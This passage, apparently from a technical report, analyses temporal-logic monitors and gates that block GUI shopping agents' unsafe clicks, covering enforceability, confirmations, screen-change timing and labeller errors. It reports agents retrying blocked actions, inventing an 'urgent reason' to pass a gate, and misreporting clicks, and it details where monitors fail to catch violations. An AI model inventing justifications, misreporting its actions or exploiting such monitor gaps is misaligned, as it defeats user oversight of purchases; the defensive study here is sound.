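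Two of the steps can each cause exponential growth, so a formula of length n may need a monitor with about 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. Bauer and colleagues cite a proof that some formulas do need about this many. Everyday rules need far fewer. On a standard collection of specifications from software practice, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. A monitor can also avoid the second exponential step by keeping the nondeterministic automata and tracking the set of states they could be in.

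*Agentproof* also compiles its policies into automata. Simple forms need two or three states, and a rule that *b* must follow *a* within *k* steps needs *k* + 2. If a monitor captured the screen 30 times a second, a 30-second limit would take 902 states, although storing a timestamp would do the same job. Joining rules with AND multiplies their states, so three rules of three states each can produce 27 states, compared with nine if they run separately.

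Its monitor evaluated 1,000 events in 4 milliseconds. Reading a single screen takes far longer, so lookup speed hardly matters for a GUI agent.

### Rewriting the rule as the trace grows

The third construction, also known as formula progression, replaces the formula after each position with whatever remains to be checked. Take the future form of rule 2 and call it φ:

φ = G(*edit* → (¬*order* W *ok*))

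Here *ok* stands for *tot* ∧ *addr* ∧ ¬*edit*, and W means "unless". After the agent adds the kettle to the basket, the remaining formula is (¬*order* W *ok*) ∧ φ. A step with a correct summary and a harmless action reduces it to φ again. If the agent clicks order before that, the formula becomes false.

A second edit before the summary gives (¬*order* W *ok*) ∧ (¬*order* W *ok*) ∧ φ. Without simplification, the formula would grow with every edit. Barringer and colleagues put it into a standard form that removes such repetitions. If the original formula has size m, the simplified one has size on the order of m·2ᵐ in the worst case, and processing each position takes time on the order of m²·2²ᵐ. In this example, the formula never has more than two parts.

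Simplification also affects whether the verdict is right. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) prove that rewriting gives exactly the correct three-valued verdicts if the simplifier is powerful enough. They illustrate the difficulty with F a ∨ F ¬a, which is true even before the monitor reads the first position, because a must be true or false there. Each half on its own is still undecided. The halves of F b ∨ F ¬c are also undecided, but so is the whole formula, so a program that combines only the verdicts on the halves can't get both formulas right.

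A live monitor can't also use stored bits for future operators because, as *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification* explains, the method would have to read the trace backwards from its end.

Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) compared rewriting with automata in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*. Rewriting handled 18% more of the benchmarks because automaton construction timed out on large formulas. Where both succeeded, automata were about twice as fast. Running the two in parallel handled about 30% more benchmarks than automata alone.

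They also tested formulas that compare numbers at different positions. One formula requires a number to rise at every step and to equal 2 at some point. If the number goes from 0 to 3, no continuation can satisfy the formula, but an automaton that treats the comparisons as plain propositions doesn't detect this. No algorithm can decide for every such formula whether a satisfying continuation exists. A gate that compares the current total with a stored one avoids this problem because it needs only those two amounts and doesn't have to consider every possible future.

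The costs compare as follows for a formula of size m:

| Construction | Rules it accepts | Preparation | Time per position | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Past only | Proportional to m | Proportional to m | One bit per temporal operator |
| Automaton | Past or future | Up to doubly exponential in m | One lookup | The table, up to doubly exponential in m |
| Rewriting | Past or future | Almost none | Up to about m²·2²ᵐ | Up to about m·2ᵐ |

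The recurrence is the natural choice for a gate when the rule has a past form. An automaton suits a short future-time rule that the operator writes once and uses in every task. Rewriting makes more sense for long formulas that a language model writes for a single purchase, because a trace of 50 positions is too short to justify preparing a large table.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

Bauer and colleagues define their three verdicts by looking at every infinite continuation of the trace. A rule is true if all continuations satisfy it, false if none does, and undecided otherwise. The monitor therefore reaches a true or false verdict at the earliest position where the outcome is certain, and that verdict never changes afterwards. Once ¬*order* U *ok* is true, for example, the monitor can stop evaluating it.

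LTL on finite traces asks instead whether the trace would satisfy the rule if it ended now. Winkler and colleagues combine this with a look at possible continuations, which divides "undecided" in two:

| Rule | What has happened so far | Three-valued verdict | Finite-trace verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(*order* → *clear*) | No order click on a covered button | undecided | satisfied for now |
| G(*order* → *clear*) | An order click on a covered button | false | violated for good |
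| F *receipt* | No receipt | undecided | violated for now |
| F *receipt* | A receipt | true | satisfied for good |

Amjad and colleagues argue against finite-trace logic for monitoring because the monitor sees only the beginning of a behaviour that continues. The argument is a good one when the monitored system is a web server, but a shopping task ends. The choice of logic doesn't affect how the gate treats an order, because the monitor reports a violation of a kettle rule at the same position under either logic.

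### Rules that never get a verdict

A rule is monitorable after a given trace if some continuation could still lead to a definite verdict. Bauer and colleagues take this definition from Pnueli and Zaks. The rule that a menu must never stay disabled forever fails the test from the start:

G F *menuEnabled*

After any finite trace, the menu may keep coming back, which satisfies the rule, or never come back, which violates it. The three-valued verdict is therefore always undecided.

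On a finite trace, the same formula holds exactly when the menu is enabled at the last position. The verdict can switch between "satisfied for now" and "violated for now" each time the menu changes, and it never becomes permanent. Winkler and colleagues describe every formula on finite traces as monitorable, but for this rule that means only that the monitor always has a temporary verdict to report.

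Even a monitorable rule can have violations that the monitor never reports. The rule F *receipt* ∧ G ¬*save* requires a receipt and forbids the agent to save the card. It is monitorable because a click on "Save my card" would make it false, but if the receipt never comes, the three-valued verdict stays undecided. The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, gives a similar example, in which the monitor for G(*press* → *red* U *green*) checks only the weaker rule with W, so a light that stays red forever causes no alarm. Someone who writes U in a kettle rule may get the same gate as with W and wrongly believe that it also enforces the requirement that the event after U eventually happens.

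Safety properties don't have this gap, since each violation shows after finitely many steps. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) proves that they are exactly the properties of the form "always, some condition on the trace up to now", so in principle an author can express every safety property using only rules of this form. But the condition may be anything computed from the trace so far, and past-time LTL can't express all such conditions.

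### What Agentproof's 15 policies show

The 15 policies in *Agentproof* all fall within the safety fragment of LTL. They cover six areas, including privacy and software deployment, and several come from published standards such as European data protection law. The same team designed the policy language and wrote the policies, making sure that they used all seven of the language's forms. *Agentproof* lists this as a limitation, since the team was unlikely to propose a requirement that the language couldn't express. The policies show that the language covers a varied set of examples, but finding out how often operators need something else would take a survey of rules from independent deployments.

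The language also redefines some liveness properties as safety properties. In ordinary LTL, a rule that b must eventually follow a is a liveness property. In *Agentproof*, `a -> F b` is violated only when a happens again before b has followed. An "until" rule likewise raises no alarm if the awaited event never happens, so it behaves like "unless". Five policies use `a -> F b`, one uses "until" and one uses a chain of follow-ups, so at least seven of the 15 would include a liveness requirement under ordinary LTL.

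This change matters for a gate. The policy `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve` is meant to ensure that someone approves each software release, but the first release without approval only moves the automaton into a waiting state, and the violation comes with the second. A kettle rule written the same way would let the agent buy one kettle without approval and block only the next purchase. G(*order* → O *approve*) blocks the first purchase, but the language has no past operators. It also has no form that renews a ban after every edit, so it can't express the corrected rule 2 either.

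## Blocking an action before it reaches the screen

The monitor can work out that an order click would break a rule, but only the gate can stop the click. The gate handles each action in five steps:

1. The gate intercepts the action and takes a fresh snapshot of the screen.
2. The labeller evaluates the propositions for this screen and this action.
3. The gate copies the monitor's stored bits and advances the copy by one position.
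4. Depending on the result, the gate allows the action, holds it, asks the user or blocks it.
5. If the gate allows the action, it checks the screen once more, sends the action and keeps the copy. If it blocks the action, it discards the copy and records the screen as a position without an action.

The copy keeps the monitor from recording an action that never happened. Suppose a rule forbids gift wrapping and the agent tries to add it on the summary page. Adding it is an edit, so the copy marks the total on the screen as out of date. But the gate blocks the click, so the order doesn't change and the total is still right. If the gate kept the copy, the agent would have to look at the summary again for no reason.

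A reasonable set of decisions for the kettle would be:

| Result on the copy | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule holds | Allow | The right total and address appeared, and no edit followed |
| A fact is unknown and the page is still changing | Hold, then read again | The delivery charge is still loading |
| A fact is unknown, but the agent can find it | Block, and suggest where to look | The summary is further up the page |
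| A fact is unknown, and only the user can settle it | Ask the user | The page cuts off the end of the address |
| The action would break a rule | Block with a reason | The total is £43 |

A user who gets the last message may decide that £43 is acceptable. The user's answer should change the limit in the labeller, and the gate should evaluate the click again. If the answer overrode the block instead, the click would go through even if the total had risen to £48 while the user was thinking.

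The gate protects the user only if every action passes through it, which is becoming harder to ensure. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends code execution over the older list of clicks and keystrokes. The model writes a script, for instance in Python with the PyAutoGUI library, and one script can contain many clicks as well as loops and conditions. Checking each click as the script makes it is simpler than inspecting the script, which would require the gate to predict every click. The check has to run outside the Python session because variables persist there from one script to the next, and a script could replace the checking function. The sandbox also has to block any other access to the mouse and keyboard.

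### What a gate can enforce

The theory of such gates begins with Fred Schneider's security automaton (2000), which reads a program's steps one at a time and halts the program at the first step that would break the policy. Schneider showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to agents that use tools. Ray's gate replaces a forbidden action with one that has no effect, rather than halting the agent.

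Ray requires a gate to be sound, meaning that no sequence of proposals gets a violation past it, and transparent, meaning that it never changes a compliant sequence. A gate can meet both requirements for exactly those policies that are safety properties and whose permitted histories it can recognise with its memory. For these policies, the gate tracks the history and blocks any action that would make it a forbidden one. If a policy is not a safety property, some infinite run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run could still be extended to a compliant one. A transparent gate must allow each step of that run, because the agent may yet comply, so it lets the whole violating run through.

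An edit automaton is a stronger kind of monitor that can withhold actions and release them later. In Ray's example, a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, so the automaton holds the payment back until the agent proposes the confirmation, then sends both. A gate that decides at once can't enforce this rule, since it can't recall a payment and must not block one that the agent would have confirmed. The stronger monitor would seldom help a GUI agent, though. After the agent proposes clicking "Place order", it needs to see the next page before it can choose another action, and that page won't appear while the monitor withholds the click.

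Ray's histories contain only the agent's actions. On a screen, the shop acts too, and a gate has no power over the shop. Compare two rules:

G ¬*high*

G(*order* → ¬*high*)

Under the first formula, the screen must never show a total above £40. The shop can break that rule by raising its price, and the gate can detect this but not prevent it. Under the second, the agent must never order while such a total is showing. The gate can enforce this rule because only an order click can break it. Both rules are safety properties, as is the rule that a receipt must appear within 30 seconds of an order, which the shop breaks by doing nothing. A gate can therefore enforce a safety property on a screen only if the step that breaks it is always one of the agent's own actions. Ray cites work from 2013 that separated the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

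A rule writer can sometimes make an unenforceable rule enforceable by prohibiting an earlier action. Suppose a ticket shop automatically charges the saved card when a countdown ends. The gate cannot block a wrong charge at that point, but it can forbid the agent to start the countdown until the right total has appeared. Some of these blocks will be false, because the agent might have cancelled in time.

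Ray's exact result also assumes that every proposition is labelled correctly. If the labeller makes mistakes, the monitor has to trade missed violations against false blocks, and no decision rule can avoid this without better information about the screen. A developer can use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps missed violations below a target, but the monitor may then block many safe actions. Ray tested this with 23 language models that judged whether a request was harmful. With a target of 5% missed violations, the only threshold that qualified for any of them was one that blocked everything. This is weak evidence about the judges, because the test set had only 35 violations, about half of which were used to choose each threshold, and the standard form of the method needs at least 19 examples to certify 5%. Certifying a whole task can take many more examples. If a developer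 divides a 5% risk equally among 50 actions, the monitor may miss only 0.1% of violations at each action, and certifying that would take about a thousand examples. Ray shows that a developer can avoid dividing the risk by calibrating on whole tasks.

### Gates for named tool calls

Three systems from 2026 check an agent's actions against temporal rules before the actions run. All three work on tool calls, in which the agent names a function and supplies its arguments, as in `transfer(to, amount)`.

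*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools from other developers. A skill's documentation often contains rules that nothing enforces. In one example, an agent estimates how a car's camera has moved and uses the estimate to find moving objects in the video. The rules require the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but it validates only the final result. Each call looks correct on its own because the violation is a missing step. The kettle rules similarly depend on whether the right total appeared before the click.

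When a call is pending, VIGIL turns the earlier calls into a list of typed events, fills in the rule with the objects from the current run, and gives both to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. If they can't, VIGIL blocks the call and reports which events conflict. On 152 labelled runs, it found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its reports were correct. These figures don't measure whether agents finished their tasks after a block.

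*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a company manual, such as rules for booking travel. Language models translate the manual into temporal logic and constraints on the arguments of calls. A program then turns the logic into a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment determines the outcome. By analysing the game, MENTOR can identify calls that break no rule now but make a later violation unavoidable. This solves the ticket-shop problem automatically, as long as someone has described what the environment can do.

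MENTOR also treats the agent's announcement that it has finished as a call, and blocks it while a duty is unfulfilled, for example when the agent has checked a route but booked nothing. A gate can therefore help enforce a liveness requirement by preventing the agent from stopping before it meets the requirement. In the kettle example, the rule would also need to let the agent give up, since every kettle may cost more than £40.

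*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) adds a way to tell whether the agent or its environment is responsible for a failure. A contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. Their system, ContrAgent, compiles both into automata and blocks an action when either can no longer be satisfied. A contract for buying a kettle could assume that the total changes only when the agent edits the order. If the shop raises its price at the last moment, the log records a failed assumption instead of an error by the agent. The agent needs to respond differently in each case because it can undo its own edit but not a price rise. Xiao and colleagues report results comparable with those of language-model judges and other guardrails on four benchmarks, with far less delay per call.

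### Why a click is harder to judge

The gate receives a click at (640, 520), so the labeller has to find the button at that point, and the monitor has to store a total that may have appeared two pages earlier. If the shop offered a function `place_order(total, address)`, the gate could read the total and the address from the call.

The effect of a click is also harder to predict than that of a tool call. A tool has a description and a name that stays the same when the website is redesigned, while a button may show only "Continue" or an icon. The gate has to determine whether *edit* is true before the click, but the evidence, whether the total changes, is available only afterwards. For a shop the agent has used before, the labeller could store what each button did last time. On a new site, it has to fall back on the short list of actions known to be harmless.

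Google's Gemini 3.x models return an `intent` with each action, a sentence such as "Click the search box to type the destination", according to Google's developer documentation. A gate shouldn't use this sentence to decide what a click does, because it is the model's own account of the action, which can be wrong. In one set of tests described in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, the screen changed while the model was reasoning, and the agent kept reporting that it had clicked "Place order" although the click had landed on something else. The intent is still useful for catching mismatches. If the intent is to close a banner but the labeller finds the order button under the pointer, the gate should hold the click.

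A tool call can also include the agent's expected total, so that a well-designed shop can refuse the order if its own total is different. A click doesn't include a total, so the order goes through at whatever price the shop is charging when the click arrives.

### What the agent does after a block

A GUI agent whose action is blocked without explanation sees the same page as before. It may conclude that the click missed and try again, press Enter, or look for another button with the same effect. Anand and colleagues found that when a gate only blocked calls, agents could keep attempting them and never finish. They therefore return advice with each block, naming a permitted next step. VeriSafe Agent also returns feedback to its agent, in soft and hard forms.

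In the express-delivery trace, the gate could add "Open the review page" to its explanation of the block. It can return this message as the result of the action, along with the new screenshot. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* suggests this to developers. After a block or a refused confirmation, they may send the model a different kind of feedback or end the session.

Advice is also risky because it tells the agent exactly which condition it has to meet. Anand and colleagues saw agents invent the "urgent reason" that the manual required for booking business class. The kettle rules resist this as long as their facts come from the shop's page and the user, but a rule that relied on a proposition such as "the agent has a good reason" would be vulnerable to it.

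Blocking can also change what an agent does later, for better or worse. Ray ran an agent on 949 tasks, some of which contained planted instructions, first without a gate and then with each of two gates that used a language model as the judge:

| | No gate | Stricter gate | Lighter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | none | 78% | 12% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

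The stricter gate protected against attacks by blocking most of the actions the agent attempted. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a gate can lead an agent into trouble it would otherwise have avoided. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since an agent that samples its actions can behave differently on any two runs. Still, a recording of an agent without a gate doesn't show how it will behave with one.

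Some tasks have no permitted way forward. A shop may never show the total and the address in a form that the labeller can read, or a dialog may offer only buttons that change the order. So after perhaps three blocks for the same reason, the gate should stop the agent and explain the problem to the user.

### Confirmations in current products

Large AI developers already use a simple gate that requests a person's confirmation before the agent takes an important action. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* described such prompts before critical actions in Operator, an earlier agent, and the idea has since spread to tools for building agents.

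In Google's system, a safety check inside the service can classify each proposed action as allowed, blocked or needing the user's confirmation, but the developer's program has to enforce that decision. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes two optional safeguards for business customers. One requires confirmation for sensitive or irreversible actions, and the other stops the task when it detects an indirect prompt injection. Google still labels computer use a preview and advises developers not to use it where they couldn't correct a serious error.

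OpenAI leaves more to the developer. In its documentation, it tells developers to ask for approval before the agent makes changes and to check the saved result before reporting success. In one example, the agent fills in a form for a visitor's badge, and a short function handles confirmation without a person, permitting only the name "Mira" in one field and a click on one button. In a booking demonstration, a person approves the reservation before the agent submits it. OpenAI's service can also raise a safety check on an action. The sample programs stop when this happens, and OpenAI advises developers to add human approval only if their application can handle it. Anthropic similarly advises asking before each consequential action in a batch.

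A confirmation can catch a problem that no rule covers, such as a kettle in the wrong colour. But the person may have to rely on memory if the payment page doesn't show the total, and will probably stop reading the dialogs if one appears at every step. The monitor can limit the questions to actions that its rules leave undecided, and the gate can use the trace to fill in the dialog with details, such as "Order one kettle for £38, delivered to 14 Mill Lane, York?"

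The approval should then apply to those facts, not to a click at certain coordinates. If the agent edits the order or the total changes, the approval should lapse, which the "only if still valid" pattern can express. A person may take a minute to answer, and the page can change in that time, so OpenAI's parcel example tests the click again after approval.

### The observation-to-action gap

Even without a person in the loop, the page has several seconds to change between the screenshot an agent reasons from and the arrival of its click. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* measured this observation-to-action gap with Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks and found a mean of 6.51 seconds and a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks with one model are a small sample, and a faster model or connection would shorten the gap. A gate lengthens it because the labeller also takes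 time.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, argue that the length of the gap doesn't explain why an action fails. They record four moments: when the interface changes, when the agent's controller gets a screenshot of the change, when the decision becomes final, and when the application receives the action. Depending on the order of these moments, an agent can fail in four ways:

| Failure | What happens | Example with the kettle | What a gate can do |
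|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | The evidence disappears before any screenshot shows it | An "out of stock" warning appears for one second | Watch the screen continuously |
| Stale | The agent uses an old screenshot although a newer one is available | The newest screenshot shows £43, but the agent decides from the one with £38 | Check the rules against the newest screen |
| Invalidated | A decision that was right when the agent made it becomes wrong before the click arrives | A banner pushes the order button down | Check again just before the click |
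| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has passed | A reserved price has expired | Block the click, but not make it faster |

To tell these apart, Chen and Wang built ChronotopeGym, a set of five small tasks in which something changes while the agent is thinking. A notification disappears, a balloon drifts away, a security code expires, a banner moves a button, or a trading signal switches from "buy" to "sell". Each task runs in three modes. In Paused, the interface waits for the agent, while in Live it keeps changing. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as in Live, at the same times, but an answer that was right at the start still counts. Replay shows whether the changing screenshots alone confuse the agent, and the drop in performance from Replay to Live shows the effect of acting after the screen has changed.

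An agent that uses one step to plan and another to locate its target succeeded in 96% of trials in Replay but only 29% in Live. Chen and Wang don't break these two figures down by task, but their detailed tests show the same pattern. Qwen3.8-27B clicked the notification every time in Paused and Replay but never in Live, because it took 5.3 seconds and the notification lasted only four. Its success rate also fell from 100% to 0% with the balloon and the trading signal, even though its answers arrived before the deadline.

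They then compared three responses to a change that occurs while the agent is reasoning. The controller can keep the original action, run the model again with a new screenshot, or update only the click position or the typed text. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials with the same model.

| Change | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
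| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Security code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves the button once | 0 | not reported | 100 |

Restarting works well if the screen changes once and then settles, but it fails when the screen keeps moving, because the second answer is also out of date. In the first row, restarting ruined a click that would have been right. An update took about a thousandth of a second, while a restart added up to 6.1 seconds.

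Checkout pages usually change once and settle, so a gate can block an outdated click and let the agent look again. If only the button's position has changed, the gate could instead move the click to the new position. It would then be choosing an action itself, so it would have to label the new click and check it against the rules like any other. Moving the click also can't fix a decision that is no longer right. When the trading signal reversed, the agent had to decide again, and when the total rises to £43, changing the coordinates doesn't make the click correct.

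The tasks are artificial, and Chen and Wang acknowledge that their updates are specific to each one. A program that follows a single balloon only has to detect one known object, but one that recognised the same button on any website would need the matching by text and neighbours described earlier for layout rules, and would sometimes have to return unknown.

### Checking the screen again

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* also proposes a re-check immediately before each click. It takes a new screenshot, compares it with the one that the agent reasoned from, and stops the action if any of three tests finds a difference:

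| Test | What it compares | It stops the click if |
|---|---|---|
| Around the click | A square of 160 by 160 pixels centred on the click | Structural similarity is below 0.92 |
| Rest of the screen | All other pixels, in shades of grey | More than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably |
| Window list | The titles of open windows | A new window has a title with certain warning words |

Structural similarity is a standard score that compares the patterns in two images and equals 1 if they are identical. In harmless trials it stayed at 0.97 or above. The whole check takes less than 0.1 seconds, much less than a gap of 6.51 seconds.

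Together, the tests caught every visible change but one, which the study attributes to its test set-up. No single test caught all the changes that the combination did. The tests missed almost all the changes that left no visible trace, because there was no difference in pixels to detect. The re-check stopped no actions in 30 harmless trials, which is encouraging, but the true rate of false alarms could still be almost 10%. At that rate, an agent that clicks 50 times in one task could be wrongly stopped several times.

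Those trials ran on a quiet desktop, and a shop's website may change more between screenshots. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the 0.2% threshold is about 4,150 pixels. A common size of web advert, 300 by 250 pixels, has 75,000. If a tenth of those change while the agent computes its next action, the re-check stops the click, and an animated advert would trigger this repeatedly.

The opposite error, missing a change that matters, is worse for the kettle order. In the earlier layout example, the box around the total measures 70 by 24 pixels, so a change inside it would affect at most 1,680 pixels, or 0.08% of the screen. The box is also far outside the square around the order button. A clearly visible change in the total from £38 to £43 would therefore pass all three tests.

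A monitor can do better than a pixel comparison because its rules identify which facts matter. Before an order click, the gate should run the labeller again and check whether the address, the total (if visible), the element under the pointer or anything covering the button has changed. It can ignore the advert. Reading text takes longer than comparing pixels, perhaps a few hundred milliseconds, but a purchase has few order clicks. Comparing pixels around the click is still useful because it can catch changes that no proposition covers.

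The re-check also needs the right screenshot to compare with. If the model sends a batch of five actions, the first may change the page, and every later comparison with the agent's screenshot will then show a difference. To avoid this, the gate accepts an order click only as the first action after a new screenshot, so the agent has to look at the payment page before it pays.

### The gap that remains

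The re-check shortens the time between the last screenshot and the moment the browser handles the click, but can't eliminate it. Chen and Wang note that a change in this interval can still invalidate the action. If the interval is 0.1 seconds instead of 6.51, a change at a random moment is about 65 times less likely to fall within it. The real improvement may be smaller, because the agent's own actions cause some changes. For example, moving the pointer to a button can open a menu on top of it.

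To remove the interval completely, the gate would have to freeze the computer between the check and the click, which would disrupt the programs running on it. Even then, the shop's server could change the price.

A browser can partly solve this problem. In OpenAI's browser tools, the agent can refer to a button by an identifier instead of by coordinates, and the browser finds the button at the moment of the click. The click therefore reaches the right button even if a banner has just pushed it down. However, the click still goes through if the total rises in the last tenth of a second.

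In such cases the monitor can only check the result. Once the receipt appears, the labeller can read the amount and compare it with the limit. If the shop has charged £43, the gate can stop the agent and alert the user, who may still have time to cancel the order.

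## What the pixels cannot tell the monitor

A receipt can show that the shop charged £43, but only after the gate has allowed the order. Before the click, a monitor that works from pixels can go wrong because the fact it needs isn't on the screen, or because the labeller misreads a fact that is. A better labeller reduces only the second kind of error.

### Two situations with the same pixels

Suppose the user has a personal account and a work account at the same shop, both with the home address, and the checkout page doesn't show which one is in use. The order could charge the user's own card or the employer's, and the screenshots and the clicks that led to them would be identical in both cases.

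Let w stand for everything that has happened so far, on the screen and off it. Let obs(w) stand for the part the monitor receives, namely the screenshots and the proposed actions. The monitor M computes its decision from obs(w) alone, so:

if obs(w₁) = obs(w₂), then M(obs(w₁)) = M(obs(w₂))

If the order click is safe in w₁ and harmful in w₂, a monitor that allows it misses a violation in w₂, and a monitor that blocks it makes a false block in w₁. More memory, a richer logic or a more capable model doesn't help, because the input is the same in both cases. Randomizing doesn't help either, because a monitor that blocks with probability q makes a false block in w₁ with probability q and misses the violation in w₂ with probability 1 − q, and the two add up to 1 for any q. A developer who knows how common each situation is can choose the mistake that does less harm on average, but can't rule out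 both at once.

Bollig calls two such histories indistinguishable. In one of his example systems, a hidden error never leaves an observable trace. In another, a visible signal appears two steps after the error, and in a third, the signal always appears eventually but may take arbitrarily long. A confirmation email sent to the user's work address would be such a signal, but it would come too late for the gate.

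Supervisory control theory, which studies controllers that prevent a system from taking certain steps, turns the argument into a test of whether a controller can enforce a rule. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, call two histories "lookalike" if the controller observes the same thing in both. A rule is observable if any step it permits after one history is also permitted after every lookalike history where that step is possible. It is controllable if events the controller can't prevent never break it. They cite the standard result that a controller can enforce exactly the behaviour the rule specifies, while leaving the task possible to finish, if and only if the rule is both observable and controllable. A price rise by the shop violates the controllability condition.

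The rule "order only from the personal account" fails the test. A stricter rule that passes would allow an order only if the account menu has shown the personal account and the agent has done nothing since that could switch accounts. This rule blocks some safe orders, but only until the agent opens the menu.

### Facts that the screen leaves out

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) treats a screenshot as a function of the program's state. Many states can produce the same image, so even a perfect perception model can't always recover the state. For example, a spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 may contain that number or a formula, and the formula may include hidden rows.

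*Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) lists other information that the screen may not show, including keyboard focus, the clipboard, unsaved changes, files on disk and whether a program has stopped responding. Some of this can be visible but hard to detect. For example, a saved file and an unsaved one may differ by a single character in the title bar, which a good enough labeller could read.

Shopping has its own examples:

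| Case | What the screen shows | What may differ | How the agent could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Checkout page with the home address | The personal or the work account pays | Open the account menu |
| Form | Card fields and a "Pay" button | The card number goes to the shop's payment company or to a stranger | Usually not possible from the screen |
| Content out of view | The order button | A ticked box further down adds a monthly plan | Scroll down |
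| Saved setting | "Standard delivery" | The user's profile tells the courier to leave parcels outside | Open the profile page |

The argument applies only to what the monitor has observed so far. Scrolling down makes the two histories in the third row look different, and from then on the monitor can treat them differently. The gate can therefore send the agent to the page that shows a missing fact. This doesn't work for the destination of a form, which a page doesn't have to display anywhere.

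Some facts don't exist until after the agent acts. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that types a command to change a file's permissions. The screenshot shows the command but may not show whether the permissions changed.

### Which rules survive

There is a simple test for whether a monitor can decide a rule from pixels. Keep every screenshot and every proposed action the same, and imagine changing anything else. If the truth value of a proposition could change, no labeller can determine it from pixels alone. Most of the kettle propositions have a version that passes and a nearby version that fails:

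| The pixels and actions decide this | They do not decide this |
|---|---|
| The page showed a total of at most £40 | The shop charges at most £40 |
| The page showed the home address | The courier delivers to the home address |
| Nothing visible covered the button | The click reached the button |
| The agent clicked "Place order" once | The shop registered one order |

The kettle rules need the left-hand versions, which are still worth enforcing. An agent that follows them buys the kettle on the terms the shop displayed, as a careful person would. If the shop then charges £43, the user can complain and attach the logged screenshot of the £38 total.

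*edit* is harder because it concerns what an action does. Two plus signs that look identical may run different code, and only one may change the quantity. The short list of harmless actions avoids this problem because the monitor can check an action against it from the screen. However, the list depends on an assumption about the website.

The verifier in *Task-State Governance* is similarly limited to what it can observe. It has to find visible evidence that the agent made the requested change, so an agent can't take credit for a setting that was already right. It also checks that certain protected fields show the same values as before, but only if they are observable. The verifier shares no reasoning or prompts with the agent, so the agent's mistaken account of what it did can't influence the result.

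### When the labeller misreads the page

The other problem arises even when every fact is on the screen. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the labeller gives the wrong truth value for *tot* 2% of the time and for *addr* 1% of the time, and that the errors are independent. It then rejects a correct summary with probability

1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0298, or 3.0%

A summary with the right address and a total of £43 passes if the labeller misjudges the total and reads the address correctly:

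0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198, or 2.0%

This is the chance for a single reading. Rule 2 accepts an order if *any* reading since the last change was good. If the agent scrolls around the summary page and the monitor takes ten independent readings, the chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0198)¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

The increase occurs because once one misreading sets the stored bit to true, nine later readings of £43 don't set it back. Under the stronger version of the rule, which also requires ¬*high*, each correct reading of £43 makes *high* true and clears the bit. After the tenth reading, the bit is then wrongly true only about 2% of the time, as long as the total has stayed in view.

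The problem returns when the agent can make repeated attempts, because an agent that tries to order after each of the ten readings has ten chances to succeed, even under the stronger rule. If the gate stops the agent after blocking it three times, its chance of succeeding is 5.8%.

Prohibitions have the opposite weakness. If the labeller wrongly reports that a harmless action ticks "Save my card" 1% of the time, an agent that takes 50 harmless actions has a 39% chance of at least one false block. In general, longer traces make false blocks more likely when a rule forbids something at every step, and missed violations more likely when a rule requires something to happen at least once.

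The gate can limit the damage by reading the summary again when the agent proposes the order. If *tot* and *addr* must be true in that reading too, the gate can't authorise the order on an old misreading alone, and the chance is 2.0% per attempt. This works only if the summary and the button are on the same screen. Otherwise, the gate has to send the agent back to the summary shortly before payment.

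It can also require several readings to agree. The table applies each scheme to the same invented error rates:

| Scheme | Correct summary rejected | £43 summary accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Any one of ten | Almost never | 18% |
| Two out of two | 5.9% | 0.04% |
| Two out of three | 0.26% | 0.12% |

Taking the majority of three readings reduces both errors but requires a third reading. The labeller could also require the readings to agree on the amount, not just the truth value, because two random misreadings of £43 will seldom give the same wrong number.

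All these figures assume independent errors, which are unlikely when the labeller reads the same pixels twice. If the shop's typeface makes a 4 look like a 1, the labeller may read £43 as £13 every time. With perfectly correlated errors, the £43 summary passes 2.0% of the time under every scheme in the table, so taking ten readings adds no risk and requiring agreement gives no benefit. The labeller can regain some independence by using a different recognition model, enlarging the page before the second reading, or comparing the totals on two different pages. A dishonest shop can still design a page that misleads the labeller, and an average error rate doesn't predict how often the labeller will misread that page.

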